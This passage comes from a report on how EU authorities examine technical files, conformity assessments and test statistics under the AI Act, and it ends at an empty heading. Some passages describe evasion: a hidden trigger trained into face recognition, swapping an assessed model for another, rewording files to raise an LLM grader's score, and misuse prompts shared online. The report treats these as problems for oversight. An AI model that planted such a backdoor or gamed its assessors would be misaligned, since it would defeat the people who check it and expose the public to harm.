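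The trail can break at any step. The register might list the risk but give recruiter training as the only response, though recruiters never see the applicants the tool has rejected. The design specification might say that dates are deleted, while the text sent to the model still includes them. The provider might have compared average scores for men and women, which could be equal even if the tool penalises everyone who takes a career break. The test report might cover version 2.1, which did not yet delete dates. Or the tool might have failed the test, with 9% of applicants dropping below 60, and a manager might have closed the entry the next day as "accepted" without giving a reason.

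A risk missing from the register is harder to find because the examiner has no trail to follow. If the provider never considered gaps caused by illness, the tool could discriminate against disabled applicants even if every entry in the register had a complete trail. Examiners therefore also need to start from complaints and known failures of similar products, and check whether the register covers them.

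Punzi and colleagues note that model developers only have to give companies that build on their models part of the documentation they must give the AI Office and national authorities. The maker of the CV tool may therefore not know why its bought-in model ranks one applicant above another, and the technical file may contain the developer's general description of the model instead of an explanation. The authority may then be able to get details from the developer that the maker has never seen. The Act requires a written agreement between the two companies, which could help, but the AI Office had not published its template terms for these agreements when Punzi and colleagues wrote.

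Sometimes the provider's own tools never create the record. In the doctoral thesis *Designing for Ethical AI*, Narayanan (2025) examined eight tools that automate the building of machine-learning models, tried them on hiring data, and found that actions related to fairness were often not traceable. A provider who used such a tool to correct a bias might later be unable to show what had changed or when.

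### Why a complete file can describe an unsafe system

Even a complete trail of documents depends on choices the provider made. In the example, the provider chose the 2% limit, the 18-month break to test, and the occupations the 1,000 pairs came from. A provider that set the limit at 10% could produce an equally complete file. The Act requires the provider to justify its measures, but the provider writes that justification itself. The file also describes only one version of the system, and a supplier can change the underlying model the week after the engineer signs the report.

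Plausible documentation also now takes very little effort to write. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) used a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to produce 120 excerpts of technical documentation for AI systems that did not exist. The invented systems had eight uses, including exam proctoring, hiring and credit scoring. The model first wrote an overview of a system, then a short plan for how that system would comply with or breach one of five articles of the Act, and finally the excerpt. The researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards breaches, and had to refine their prompts because simple ones produced breaches that were too obvious.

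Six people with legal training, from law students to qualified lawyers, then judged the results. Three of them scored each excerpt from 1 to 5 on how plausible it was as a large company's real documentation and on how likely the system was to comply. The median plausibility score was 4. Of the 360 compliance scores, 111 were the maximum of 5, all for systems that did not exist.

I think it is hard to avoid the conclusion that a trained reader can find a system compliant from prose alone. This does not show that an invented file would get past an authority, because the readers had not been asked to spot forgeries, and each excerpt dealt with a single article and came without the logs and signed reports of a full file.

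The readers also disagreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.651 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, which Marino and colleagues consider too low for strong conclusions. One excerpt about risk management in a credit-scoring system received scores of 1, 5 and 5. Much of the disagreement came from two readers, one strict and one lenient. Marino and colleagues also attribute the disagreement to the newness of the Act, which courts have not yet interpreted. Until they do, the outcome for a provider may depend partly on who reads its file.

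Marino and colleagues then gave the same task to ten language models. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts' median score on 113 of the 120 excerpts. The weakest, o3 mini, scored more leniently than the experts on 54.2% of excerpts and more strictly on only 1.7%. An understaffed authority might well use a model to sort files, and newer models would probably do better. But the researchers warn that developers could tailor their documentation to the model. A provider could run its draft through a similar model and reword it until the score rose, without changing the product.

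### The Grenfell test evidence

Building products are a well-documented example of how test documents can mislead. In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024) examines how manufacturers tested and sold the materials on the tower's outside walls.

The cladding panels came from the French company Arconic and had 3 mm of polyethylene, a combustible plastic, between two thin sheets of aluminium. Builders could rivet the panels flat to a frame or have them folded into "cassettes" that hung on rails. In December 2004 a French laboratory tested both forms. The riveted panel appeared to earn a European fire rating of class B. The laboratory stopped the cassette test after 850 seconds because the panel was giving off too much heat, and that form received no rating. Arconic still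 told customers that the product was class B in both forms.

Arconic applied for a certificate from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a commercial certifier whose approval many British buyers expected. The application form asked for all relevant data from the previous three years, and Arconic left out both 2004 tests. When the BBA asked for fire data on the polyethylene panel, Arconic's technical contact, Claude Wehrle, sent only the riveted result. The BBA issued a certificate in January 2008 that covered the panel without distinguishing between the riveted and cassette forms. Six years later Arconic sent that certificate to the Grenfell cladding contractor, and the panels were installed on the tower as cassettes.

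The Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded that Arconic had deliberately and dishonestly concealed the cassette result. Wehrle, who declined to give oral evidence, said in his written statement that the company had considered it a rogue result. The panel responded that if the company had believed this, it had every reason to repeat the test, and that Arconic's later tests showed the result was not a fluke.

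Even the good result was doubtful. The laboratory had tested the riveted panel with an air gap of at least 50 mm behind it, while later tests used a more realistic 20 mm. In a 2016 email, Wehrle wrote that Arconic had passed by "arranging" the system. The inquiry did not establish exactly what he meant, but found it more likely than not that the test did not represent normal use.

The Inquiry found similar problems with insulation. Celotex passed a large-scale fire test in 2014 with a wall that contained extra fire-resisting boards, then left the boards out of its marketing description. Kingspan used a test of one wall to sell its insulation for tall buildings of other designs. In a statement in Designing Buildings' *Product manufacturers respond to Grenfell inquiry phase 2 final report*, Celotex said that its own review after the fire uncovered information previously unknown to its management,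 and that it disclosed the results promptly.

An AI provider could mislead in the same ways. It could test a CV tool on neatly typed English CVs and sell it for scanned CVs in ten languages, much as Arconic used the riveted result to sell cassettes. It could file a good result for an old version, or leave out a bad run as a fluke. The AI Act forbids some of this by requiring all test reports, and a provider that misleads an authority can be fined. But Arconic's contract with the BBA also required it to disclose its test data, and such a duty has little effect if nobody else knows that the missing test took place.

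### What an examiner can still learn from documents

The papers were misleading, but the BBA also failed to read them closely. The French classification report stated that class B applied only to the riveted form, while the BBA was preparing a certificate for both the riveted and cassette forms. Anyone who compared the two documents could have noticed the gap and asked for the cassette test. The BBA's project manager told the Inquiry that he thought the fixing method was irrelevant because the BBA was assessing the panel as it left the factory.

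The best argument for demanding files despite their weaknesses is that reading them is the cheapest way to find out what a provider never tested. Marino and colleagues cite estimates of up to two and a half days and about €7,500 to assess one system. Those estimates date from 2021, before lawmakers settled the final text, so the real cost may be higher. To test a product from scratch, an authority would have to get access to it, decide what to test, build test cases and find people who can run them. With the file, an examiner can list the languages, groups and uses for which the provider sells the system and mark those that have a test report. The authority should spend its own testing budget on the rest.

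A missing test report is also stronger evidence than a favourable one. A provider has every reason to include a favourable test, so if the file has no report on Polish CVs, the provider probably never ran the test or didn't like the result. Either possibility justifies further questions. A favourable report may reflect an easy test, but it still commits the provider to a specific claim. An authority can check a claim such as "the software deletes employment dates" with a handful of CVs.

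The method is only as good as the examiner's list. If neither the provider nor the examiner thinks to ask how the tool treats CVs written with a chatbot, nobody will notice that the test is missing.

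## Conformity assessment before sale

The AI Act has two procedures for conformity assessment. Most high-risk AI systems go through internal control (Annex VI), in which the provider assesses its own system and no one outside the provider has to read the technical file before sale. Under the other procedure (Annex VII), a notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical file, and can then ask for data, tests and eventually the model.

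Article 43 determines which conformity assessment procedure applies to each system. Lawmakers left it out of the postponement, so it has formally applied since August 2026. However, no provider has to complete either procedure until the high-risk rules start to apply.

### Internal control by the provider

*Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* requires the provider to verify that its quality management system complies with Article 17 and to examine the technical file to judge whether the AI system meets the high-risk requirements. The provider must also verify that its design and development process and its monitoring after sale match the file. It then signs the declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking.

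For the CV-scoring tool, a compliance officer might check that every planned test was run, that the signed reports support the accuracy figures, and that the engineers worked as the file describes. Annex VI does not require the officer to be independent of the team that built the tool or to write a report on the check. An authority that later asks how the company checked compliance may therefore receive only the file and a signature.

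Lawmakers explained in recital 125 of the Act that they limited outside assessment, "at least in an initial phase", because professional certifiers had little experience with these risks. This reasoning has some merit, since a notified body that has spent decades on pressure vessels doesn't know much about exam scoring, and its certificate could give buyers more confidence than it deserves. The Commission can later extend Annex VII to more systems through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

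### Which systems an outside body examines

*Article 43 Conformity assessment* currently requires no outside assessment before sale for AI systems in seven of the eight areas listed in Annex III.

| System | Procedure before sale | Outside assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, justice and democratic processes (Annex III, points 2 to 8) | Internal control | None |
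| Biometrics (Annex III, point 1), where the provider fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications | Internal control or Annex VII, as the provider prefers | Only if the provider wants one |
| Biometrics in other cases | Annex VII | Notified body, or a public authority for police, immigration and asylum systems |
| Products under Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices | The sector's own procedure, with most of Annex VII added | Usually a notified body |
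| Products under Annex I, Section B, such as cars and machinery | The sector's own procedure | Depends on sector law |

Biometrics covers remote identification, sorting people by biometric traits, and emotion recognition. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the provider's choice of procedure depends on harmonised standards or common specifications, which are substitute rules the Commission can write if standards are missing. The provider must go to a notified body if neither exists or if it uses a standard only in part.

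Until the delayed standards are complete, every new biometric system needs an outside assessment. Once they are, a provider that follows them can put a face-recognition system on the market without that assessment, and independent checks will not be guaranteed in any of the eight areas.

Where police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the biometric system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body in the Annex VII procedure. It will already have the evidence if someone complains later, but it may be slow to find fault with a system it approved.

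#### Products with AI inside

The procedure for AI in regulated products changed in 2026. Jacobs, Kuch and two colleagues (2026) mapped the procedures available under each of the product laws in Section A in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. All four work for Germany's accreditation body, which checks the competence of assessors, but they write in their own name. They found that many of these laws let a maker choose a procedure in which nobody audits its quality system. For example, a notified body might examine one specimen, after which the maker undertakes to build the rest to match.

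Jacobs and colleagues argue that one inspection is inadequate for AI because it reveals little about a system that keeps learning or whose outputs nobody can fully predict. They argue that the assessor also needs to know how the company handles unexpected behaviour. The original AI Act added the Annex VII provisions on data, tests and the model to the sector procedures, but not those on the quality system.

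The Commission's draft amendment would have added the quality-system review but deleted the provisions on data, tests and the model. Some makers could then have obtained approval without anyone testing the AI. The European Parliament and Council adopted a text that adds the quality-system review and regular audits and keeps those provisions.

Some product laws let a maker assess its own product, without an outside assessor, if it follows harmonised standards. The maker of a product containing high-risk AI can still do this if it also follows standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

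The other gap concerns custom-made medical devices. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of software made to order that informs decisions on diagnosis or treatment, where a mistake could kill the patient. Medical-device law puts such software in its highest risk class but requires no third-party assessment, because the software is custom-made and not implanted. The AI Act classifies AI in a product as high-risk based on whether the product needs that assessment, so none of the Act's high-risk rules apply to this software, and an authority could not demand a technical file for it under the Act. The 2026 changes to the classification rules do not close this gap.

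### The order of access under Annex VII

Suppose a company sells face-recognition software that stadiums use to spot banned fans, and no harmonised standard is available. The provider reports that the software wrongly flags one spectator in 10,000, or about four people in a crowd of 40,000. The European Commission's Annex VII page sets out the order in which the notified body can look behind that figure:

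1. The provider applies to a notified body of its choice, and declares in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another. The body assesses the quality system and reads the technical file, including the report behind the one-in-10,000 figure.
2. Where relevant, and as far as its task requires, the body gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, if appropriate through a remote connection. It could count how many older women or dark-skinned men appear in the test photographs, and check whether the same faces appear in the training data.
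3. The body can require more evidence or further tests, such as a trial under floodlights in the rain. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, the body must carry out adequate tests itself, "as appropriate".
4. If all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, the body can make a reasoned request for the trained model, including its relevant parameters, the numbers the model learned in training. The provider keeps the protection of intellectual-property and trade-secret law.

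Testing the software at the third step needs only black-box access, in which the tester supplies inputs and sees outputs. The fourth step gives white-box access, which lets the tester examine the system's internal parts. For most faults, starting with black-box access probably does little to hinder the assessor. If the software misidentifies people of one ethnic group, the assessor will find the fault faster by testing it on a well-chosen set of photographs than by examining its parameters.

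This procedure could do more harm where the fault has a rare trigger. For example, a dishonest engineer might train the software to ignore anyone wearing a certain badge. The software would do well in ordinary tests, so the body would have no reason to call them insufficient and no ground for requesting the model. It would probably never get to examine the parameters, though it might not find the trick even if it did.

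A provider that builds on another company's model may not have the model's parameters or original training data to hand over. In that case, the notified body depends on the written agreement between the two companies.

The assessor also needs data of its own. Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a position paper by the association of medical-device notified bodies, foresees access to makers' data sets in line with data-protection law and, where necessary, independent, well-documented data for additional tests. Independent data matters because a system tuned to its provider's test set will do well on that set, whoever runs the test. Such data is scarce in medicine and may be scarcer for stadium crowds.

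#### The decision and what follows it

If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate, which lasts at most four years for Annex III systems and five for products. If the system fails, the body must refuse it a certificate and give detailed reasons. If the fault lies in the training data, the refusal must explain what was wrong with the data, and the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

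A notified body's reasoned refusal to issue a certificate would be very useful to an authority, because it records what an outsider found and when the provider learned of it. Notified bodies must also tell one another about certificates they refuse, which makes it harder for a provider to try one body after another until one approves.

After approval, the body must carry out periodic audits, during which it may run additional tests. The provider must let it into the premises where design, development and testing take place, and must tell it about changes that could affect compliance or the intended purpose.

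An authority should also check whether the notified body was competent to issue the certificate. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council added a list of codes that limits each notified body to certain kinds of AI. Separate codes cover remote biometric identification and emotion recognition, and others cover the underlying technology, such as image processing, generative AI or agentic AI. If a body without the generative-AI code has certified a generative system, the authority can challenge the certificate without examining the tests.

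### What harmonised standards do to the evidence

Under either procedure, the provider has to show "an appropriate level of accuracy", but the Act doesn't set a figure. A harmonised standard could specify how many faces the stadium provider should test, how to divide them into groups and how to report errors. A provider that followed the standard could file its results without having to defend the method.

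Without a standard to rely on, the provider must explain why 1,000 faces were enough. If the provider relies on a standard, the presumption of conformity means that an authority that doubts the software must show that the provider departed from the standard, or that the software breaches the Act despite following it. An authority can also act against a compliant system that still presents a risk. A member state that thinks a standard is too weak can object to it, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the standard's citation in the Official Journal.

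How much this helps or hinders an authority depends on what the standard contains. Results from different providers would be comparable if the standard set test methods and limits, but not if it mostly prescribed procedures. Buscemi and colleagues point out that ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, has process requirements but no verification procedures specific to the Act. If a European standard requires providers to set an error limit but doesn't specify the number, a provider could choose a generous one and still claim the presumption. The authority would then have to prove that the limit was inappropriate, which is a question standards were supposed to settle.

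A high-risk AI system that satisfies the conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, under a provision that the European Parliament and Council added in 2026. The test evidence may therefore be in a file that the maker compiled for the Cyber Resilience Act.

#### Where the European standards stand

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are drafting the standards through their joint committee on AI, JTC 21. The Commission requested the standards in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The drafts cover risk management, quality management, data, bias, accuracy and robustness, human oversight, logging and cybersecurity. In October 2025, after the deadline had passed, the two organisations agreed to let some drafts skip a final vote if the earlier vote was favourable, and aimed to have the standards ready by the end of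 2026.

Even if they meet that date, the presumption of conformity will not apply until the standards are cited in the Official Journal, so a provider preparing for December 2027 should probably plan to justify at least some of its methods itself.

The 2026 Regulation also requires the Commission to request standards that cover the AI Act and existing product laws together. A device maker could then use one set of tests for both. These joint standards are to build on the AI standards, so they will presumably arrive later.

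### Type approval of automated driving

European rules for self-driving vehicles give outside bodies much more control over the evidence before sale. The public authority that approves each type of vehicle usually works with a technical service, an organisation it has designated to carry out tests. Since 2022, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 has set the requirements for approving fully automated driving systems.

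The manufacturer first describes the system and its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds and weather in which it may drive itself. The assessors audit the manufacturer's safety management system and examine its hazard analysis. They test the vehicle on a track, where they can stage dangerous situations, and in ordinary traffic on public roads. If the manufacturer relies on simulation, it must show that the simulation predicts what the real vehicle does. After approval, the manufacturer has to monitor vehicles in service and report safety-relevant events.

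Authorities combine these methods because none would be enough alone. The Regulation includes an indicative target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. A fleet would have to drive about 30 million hours without a death to support that figure at the usual 95% confidence. A thousand cars driving day and night would need more than three years to do this, and any significant software update in that time would raise the question of whether the earlier hours still counted. Track tests cover dangers that rarely occur on the road, and the audit gives some reason to trust the manufacturer's work on situations that nobody tested.

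The United Nations forum for vehicle rules (WP.29) has been preparing a regulation on automated driving systems that follows the same approach. A parallel text is meant for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. WP.29 had scheduled its vote for June 2026, but even if the regulation passed, governments would have six months from formal notification to object, so it could not be in force in early December 2026. Until it is in force, manufacturers have to use the EU's own rules or narrower UN regulations, such as Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping. Germany's vehicle authority approved the first system under No. 157, for a Mercedes, in December 2021.

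#### Safety cases

The draft UN rules centre the assessment on a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. A safety case consists of claims, the evidence for them, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims.

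A carmaker might claim that its vehicle stops for pedestrians at night at up to 50 km/h. Its evidence could be 200 track runs with a moving dummy and 100,000 simulated runs. The carmaker would have to explain why the dummy resembles a real person to the car's sensors, and why the simulated runs cover the situations that matter. An assessor can then challenge a particular step in the argument, for example by pointing out that every dummy wore light clothing.

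A technical file under the AI Act could contain the same test reports without this argument. Annex IV requires providers to give reasons for some choices, such as the performance measures, but does not require them to explain in one place why all the evidence together shows that the system is safe enough. An examiner has to work that out from the file, and may credit the provider with an argument it never made.

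Lee and colleagues explain why the method is harder to use for AI than for aircraft or nuclear plants. Engineers design an aircraft control system to a specification, but AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. There may also be no correct answer to test against. For example, nobody knows how a rejected applicant would have done in the job, so the maker of a CV tool may only be able to argue that it does no worse than the recruiters did, whose own performance was never certified. A supplier can also update the underlying model outside the system owner's control, which undermines an argument about the old version. Lee and colleagues propose templates and continuous updating in response. That would keep the argument current, but the assessor would have to assess an argument that keeps changing.

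A safety case can also be flawed. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed serious fire hazards, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that a long service record meant the aircraft was safe. The developer of a popular AI system could easily make the same assumption. A safety case is therefore most useful when someone outside the company has the time and skill to look for flaws in it and can run tests to find them.

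### The PIP implants and the duty to inspect

The Annex VII route depends on how thoroughly a notified body investigates. The best-known failure of such a body involved breast implants, a far simpler product than an AI system. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) obtained approval on the basis of medical-grade silicone, then filled many of its implants with cheaper industrial silicone. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received PIP implants before French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

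PIP's notified body, the German certification company TÜV Rheinland, assessed PIP's quality system and visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008. PIP knew about every visit in advance. TÜV Rheinland did not test the implants or look at the business records, and PIP's founder later admitted that staff had hidden the evidence from the auditors.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her PIP implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for damages. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU Court of Justice what the medical-device directive required of a notified body.

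In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (C-219/15), the Court ruled in February 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections or to examine devices or the manufacturer's business records. But if evidence indicated that a device might not comply, the body had to do everything necessary to fulfil its obligations. The Court also held that the procedure existed to protect patients, and left the conditions for liability largely to national law. Schmitt lost in Germany, but in 2021 a French appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent towards other women.

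Under the ruling, a notified body must investigate once it sees signs of non-compliance, but it is unlikely to see any if it never checks the invoices. However, notified bodies are not police, and having to test every device for fraud would make assessment far slower and more expensive. The Court's answer follows from the wording of the directive, which gave the body the power to make unannounced visits but did not generally oblige it to use that power.

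EU lawmakers then changed the wording for medical devices. The 2017 Medical Device Regulation requires notified bodies to carry out unannounced audits at least once every five years and test samples during them. Annex VII of the AI Act requires periodic audits, but not unannounced ones, and the body "may" carry out additional tests during them. A court that followed *Schmitt* would probably read this as allowing the body to test without generally requiring it to. Before approval, the body must run its own tests, but only if it isn't satisfied with the provider's.

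AI in medical devices will benefit from the stricter device rules, but for a stand-alone biometric system, the notified body would have to choose to make unannounced checks. A provider could commit the software equivalent of PIP's fraud by submitting one model for assessment and supplying customers with a cheaper one. An auditor at the provider's office would see the approved model, so the notified body might learn more by opening an ordinary customer account and repeating some of the approval tests.

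### Whether product methods can protect fundamental rights

All these procedures come from a tradition concerned mainly with physical harm. Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, argue that the Act's combination of product safety and fundamental rights can fail if it ignores the structural differences between the two legal traditions. They attribute the difficulty to the pace of technical change, the way a regulatory frame shapes what regulators notice, and institutions' tendency to keep working as they did before.

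Product-safety law and rights law treat errors differently. If software that monitors online exams wrongly accuses 1% of honest students of cheating, a product assessor would ask whether that rate is an acceptable risk for the software's intended purpose. Under rights law, the questions are whether the school had a good enough reason to treat an accused student this way and whether she could challenge the result. The answers depend largely on how the school uses the software, which might be tolerable if a teacher reviews each recording but unlawful if an accusation means automatic failure. However, the provider completes its assessment before it knows which school will buy the software.

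Product methods also leave some decisions about rights to engineers and companies. Engineers on a standards committee may settle how to measure bias, even though that choice can determine which group bears more of the errors. Jacobs and colleagues add that procedures meant to find faults in physical production may miss harms to rights, such as when user feedback gradually makes a system more biased. In the seven Annex III areas with no outside assessor, many of the main risks are to rights, and the company that gains from selling the system decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

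The main reply is that the Act adds to rights law and does not replace it. A rejected applicant can still bring a discrimination claim against an employer whose CV tool carries the CE marking. Her chances may be better, because the Act makes the provider produce accuracy figures for different groups that would otherwise not exist. Courts already use statistics to decide whether a neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage, so this part of rights law fits reasonably well with product testing.

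Under the 2026 amendments, a public body that enforces equality or other fundamental rights can ask the market surveillance authority for documents created under the Act if it needs them for its work. The authority must give access without undue delay and, where necessary, obtain the documents from the provider or deployer. An equality body could therefore use a file that a product inspector would have read for a different purpose.

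The reply is convincing where the harm is a measurable difference in error rates, but weaker where the objection is to the use itself. A face-recognition system could identify everyone at a demonstration with perfect accuracy and pass every test in Annex VII, and people might still stay at home because the police could name them. A notified body has no test for that, so a court should give its certificate little weight when deciding whether the police were entitled to use the system.

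## Test records and what their numbers support

When a harm shows up as a measurable error, the AI Act will require the provider to define a pass before running the test. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers must test a high-risk system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. A metric is the quantity the provider measures, such as the share of spectators a face-recognition system wrongly flags. A threshold is the value the metric must reach or stay below. The Act doesn't define "probabilistic". It most naturally means a limit on how often the system may fail, since nobody can promise that it never will.

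The European Commission's *Article 15* page also requires the provider to declare the system's levels of accuracy, and the metrics behind them, in the instructions for use it gives customers. An authority can compare these claims with the test reports in the technical file. The provider doesn't have to print a margin of error next to the accuracy figures.

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that the Commission's request for standards defines "accuracy" broadly, as a system's capability to perform its task. The Commission warns against confusing this with statistical accuracy, which is the share of answers that are correct. A provider can therefore choose a different measure, but has to justify it.

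Both duties take effect with the high-risk rules, in December 2027 or August 2028. Until then, an EU authority will see test records mostly because another law requires them, or because it is investigating a prohibited practice or a general-purpose model. The statistics work the same way in all these cases.

### What a usable test record contains

An examiner needs enough detail to repeat the test and to notice what the provider left out.

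| Part of the record | What it should include | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| System version | The exact model and software build, and which filters were on | The score belongs to a different product |
| Settings | Prompt wording, connected tools, length limits, and "temperature", which controls how much answers vary at random | Nobody can reproduce the result |
| Test items | Every input, and the right answer where there is one | The items were easy, or the model had seen them in training |
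| Sampling method | Where the items came from and how the provider chose them | The score covers only the cases that were easiest to collect |
| Scoring rule | What counts as a failure, and who or what did the grading | The provider counts a partly harmful answer as a success |
| Every run | Failed, crashed and abandoned runs too, with dates and reasons | The provider files the best of several attempts |
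| Uncertainty | The number of trials and failures, the range of rates they support, and the method used to calculate it | A reader trusts 99% from 100 trials as much as 99% from 100,000 |

The test logs in the technical file can reveal runs that have no report. If engineers stopped a run halfway because it was going badly, it may have left only a log. An examiner should therefore compare the number of runs in the logs with the number of reports.

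The scoring rule needs particular care when another AI model does the grading, which is now common because human graders are slow and expensive. If the grading model misses half of all harmful answers, a system that fails 20 times in 1,000 will appear to fail about 10 times. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, advises evaluators to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. It also advises them to record every change they make while refining a test, why they made it and how it affected the results.

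Published test results rarely include all the basic settings needed to repeat the test. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both published results, the outside evaluators gave 16.6% of the settings and the developers gave none.

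For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually had nothing to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Developers may keep much better records internally than they publish. If so, an authority that can demand the logs has a large advantage over one that must rely on a company's announcement.

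### The rule of three

Suppose a provider runs a number of independent trials, *n*, and sees no failures. The true failure rate, *p*, could still be above zero, because a system that rarely fails will often get through a short test. A simple calculation shows how high the rate could be:

1. The chance that one trial goes well is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*.
2. Look for the failure rate at which a perfect result would have only a 5% chance: (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.
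3. Take natural logarithms of both sides: *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.
4. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. So *n* × *p* ≈ 3, and *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a test produces no failures in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than that bound, the chance of seeing at least one failure would have been more than 95%.

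After 3,000 trials without a failure, a failure rate of 0.1% is still possible. If people use the system 10 million times a day, that rate would mean 10,000 failures a day. The real number might be far lower, even zero, but the test can't show that.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still possible | Failures a day at that rate, with 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
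| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

The provider of the stadium software in the previous section claimed one false alarm per 10,000 spectators. If it tested the software on 1,000 spectators and got no false alarms, the rate could still be 0.3%, which would mean 120 false alarms in a crowd of 40,000. To support its claim, the provider would need to test about 30,000 spectators without a false alarm.

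A test with one failure can still support a low upper bound on the failure rate. For *n* trials, the bound is about 3/*n* with no failures, 4.7/*n* with one and 6.3/*n* with two. A provider that sees one failure in 3,000 trials can therefore say that the rate is probably below 0.16%, so it has little to gain from calling the failure a fluke and leaving it out, unless it had promised zero failures.

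The same reasoning applies when a system fails more often. In the earlier CV-scoring example, a career break pushed 11 of 1,000 applicants below the cut-off, and the provider's limit was 2%. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably consistent with the result, is about 0.55% to 1.96%, so the test narrowly supports the provider's claim. If the provider had tested only 100 pairs of CVs and seen one failure, the measured rate would have been slightly lower, at 1%, but the true rate could have been above 5%.

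Figures for individual groups are even less certain, because each group contains fewer people. If 100 of 1,000 test CVs come from applicants with foreign qualifications and the tool reads 70 of them correctly, its true accuracy for that group could be anywhere from about 61% to 79%. An examiner should always ask how many people each group's figure is based on.

#### RAND's 275 million miles

The best-known use of this calculation concerns self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. The US death rate from crashes was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average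 of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Even that would only show that the cars were probably no worse than human drivers. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, the fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles to record that many, which would take 400 years.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove self-driving cars safe by test driving alone before selling them. Testing claims about more frequent events takes much less driving. Police recorded about 190 crashes per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million crash-free miles would support a claim about crashes in general. But a car that avoids minor collisions might still handle rare, deadly situations badly, so anyone who uses crashes to predict deaths has to show that cars with fewer crashes also cause fewer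 deaths.

### Why AI trials are often not independent

The rule of three assumes that each trial is a random draw from the situations the system will meet, and that the result of one trial doesn't help predict the next. AI tests often break these assumptions, usually in ways that favour the provider.

Suppose engineers write 100 harmful requests and have a language model reword each one 30 times, giving 3,000 prompts, and the system refuses them all. If it treats every version of a request alike, the engineers have run only 100 independent trials. The 95% upper confidence bound on the system's failure rate is then 3%, not 0.1%.

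The truth usually lies somewhere between these figures. Survey statisticians roughly correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*. Here *m* is the number of trials in each cluster, and *r* measures how alike the results within a cluster are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 30 versions of each request and an *r* of 0.2, the 3,000 trials count as about 441 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 0.7%. A test with no failures can't be used to estimate *r*, so the provider has to justify a figure from other tests.

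The same difficulty arises in medicine when a dataset contains several photographs of the same patient. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that developers may do better to divide their data by patient than by image, so that the test measures how the system performs on new patients. But dividing by patient makes it harder to balance the test set for properties of the images, such as which camera took them.

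A provider that asks 500 questions 20 times each gets 10,000 answers and learns very precisely how the system does on those questions, but much less about how it would do on others. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Its method, which NIST tested on 22 language models and three benchmarks, estimates how difficult each question is and how much each source of variation contributes to the result. An examiner should ask which of the two accuracies a provider's margin of error refers to.

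Self-driving cars have a similar problem. A hundred cars running the same software on dry, wide roads in one city could drive a very long way without encountering a situation they would all mishandle.

Random trials are an especially poor guide to deliberate misuse, because people who want a prohibited result search for a prompt that works and then share it. An image editor might produce a picture of someone undressed for one ordinary prompt in 10 million, but once somebody posts a successful prompt online, it might do so nearly every time that prompt is used. For this kind of risk, an examiner learns more from a record of how skilled testers tried to defeat the safeguards, how long they spent and how often they succeeded.

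### China's fixed pass rates

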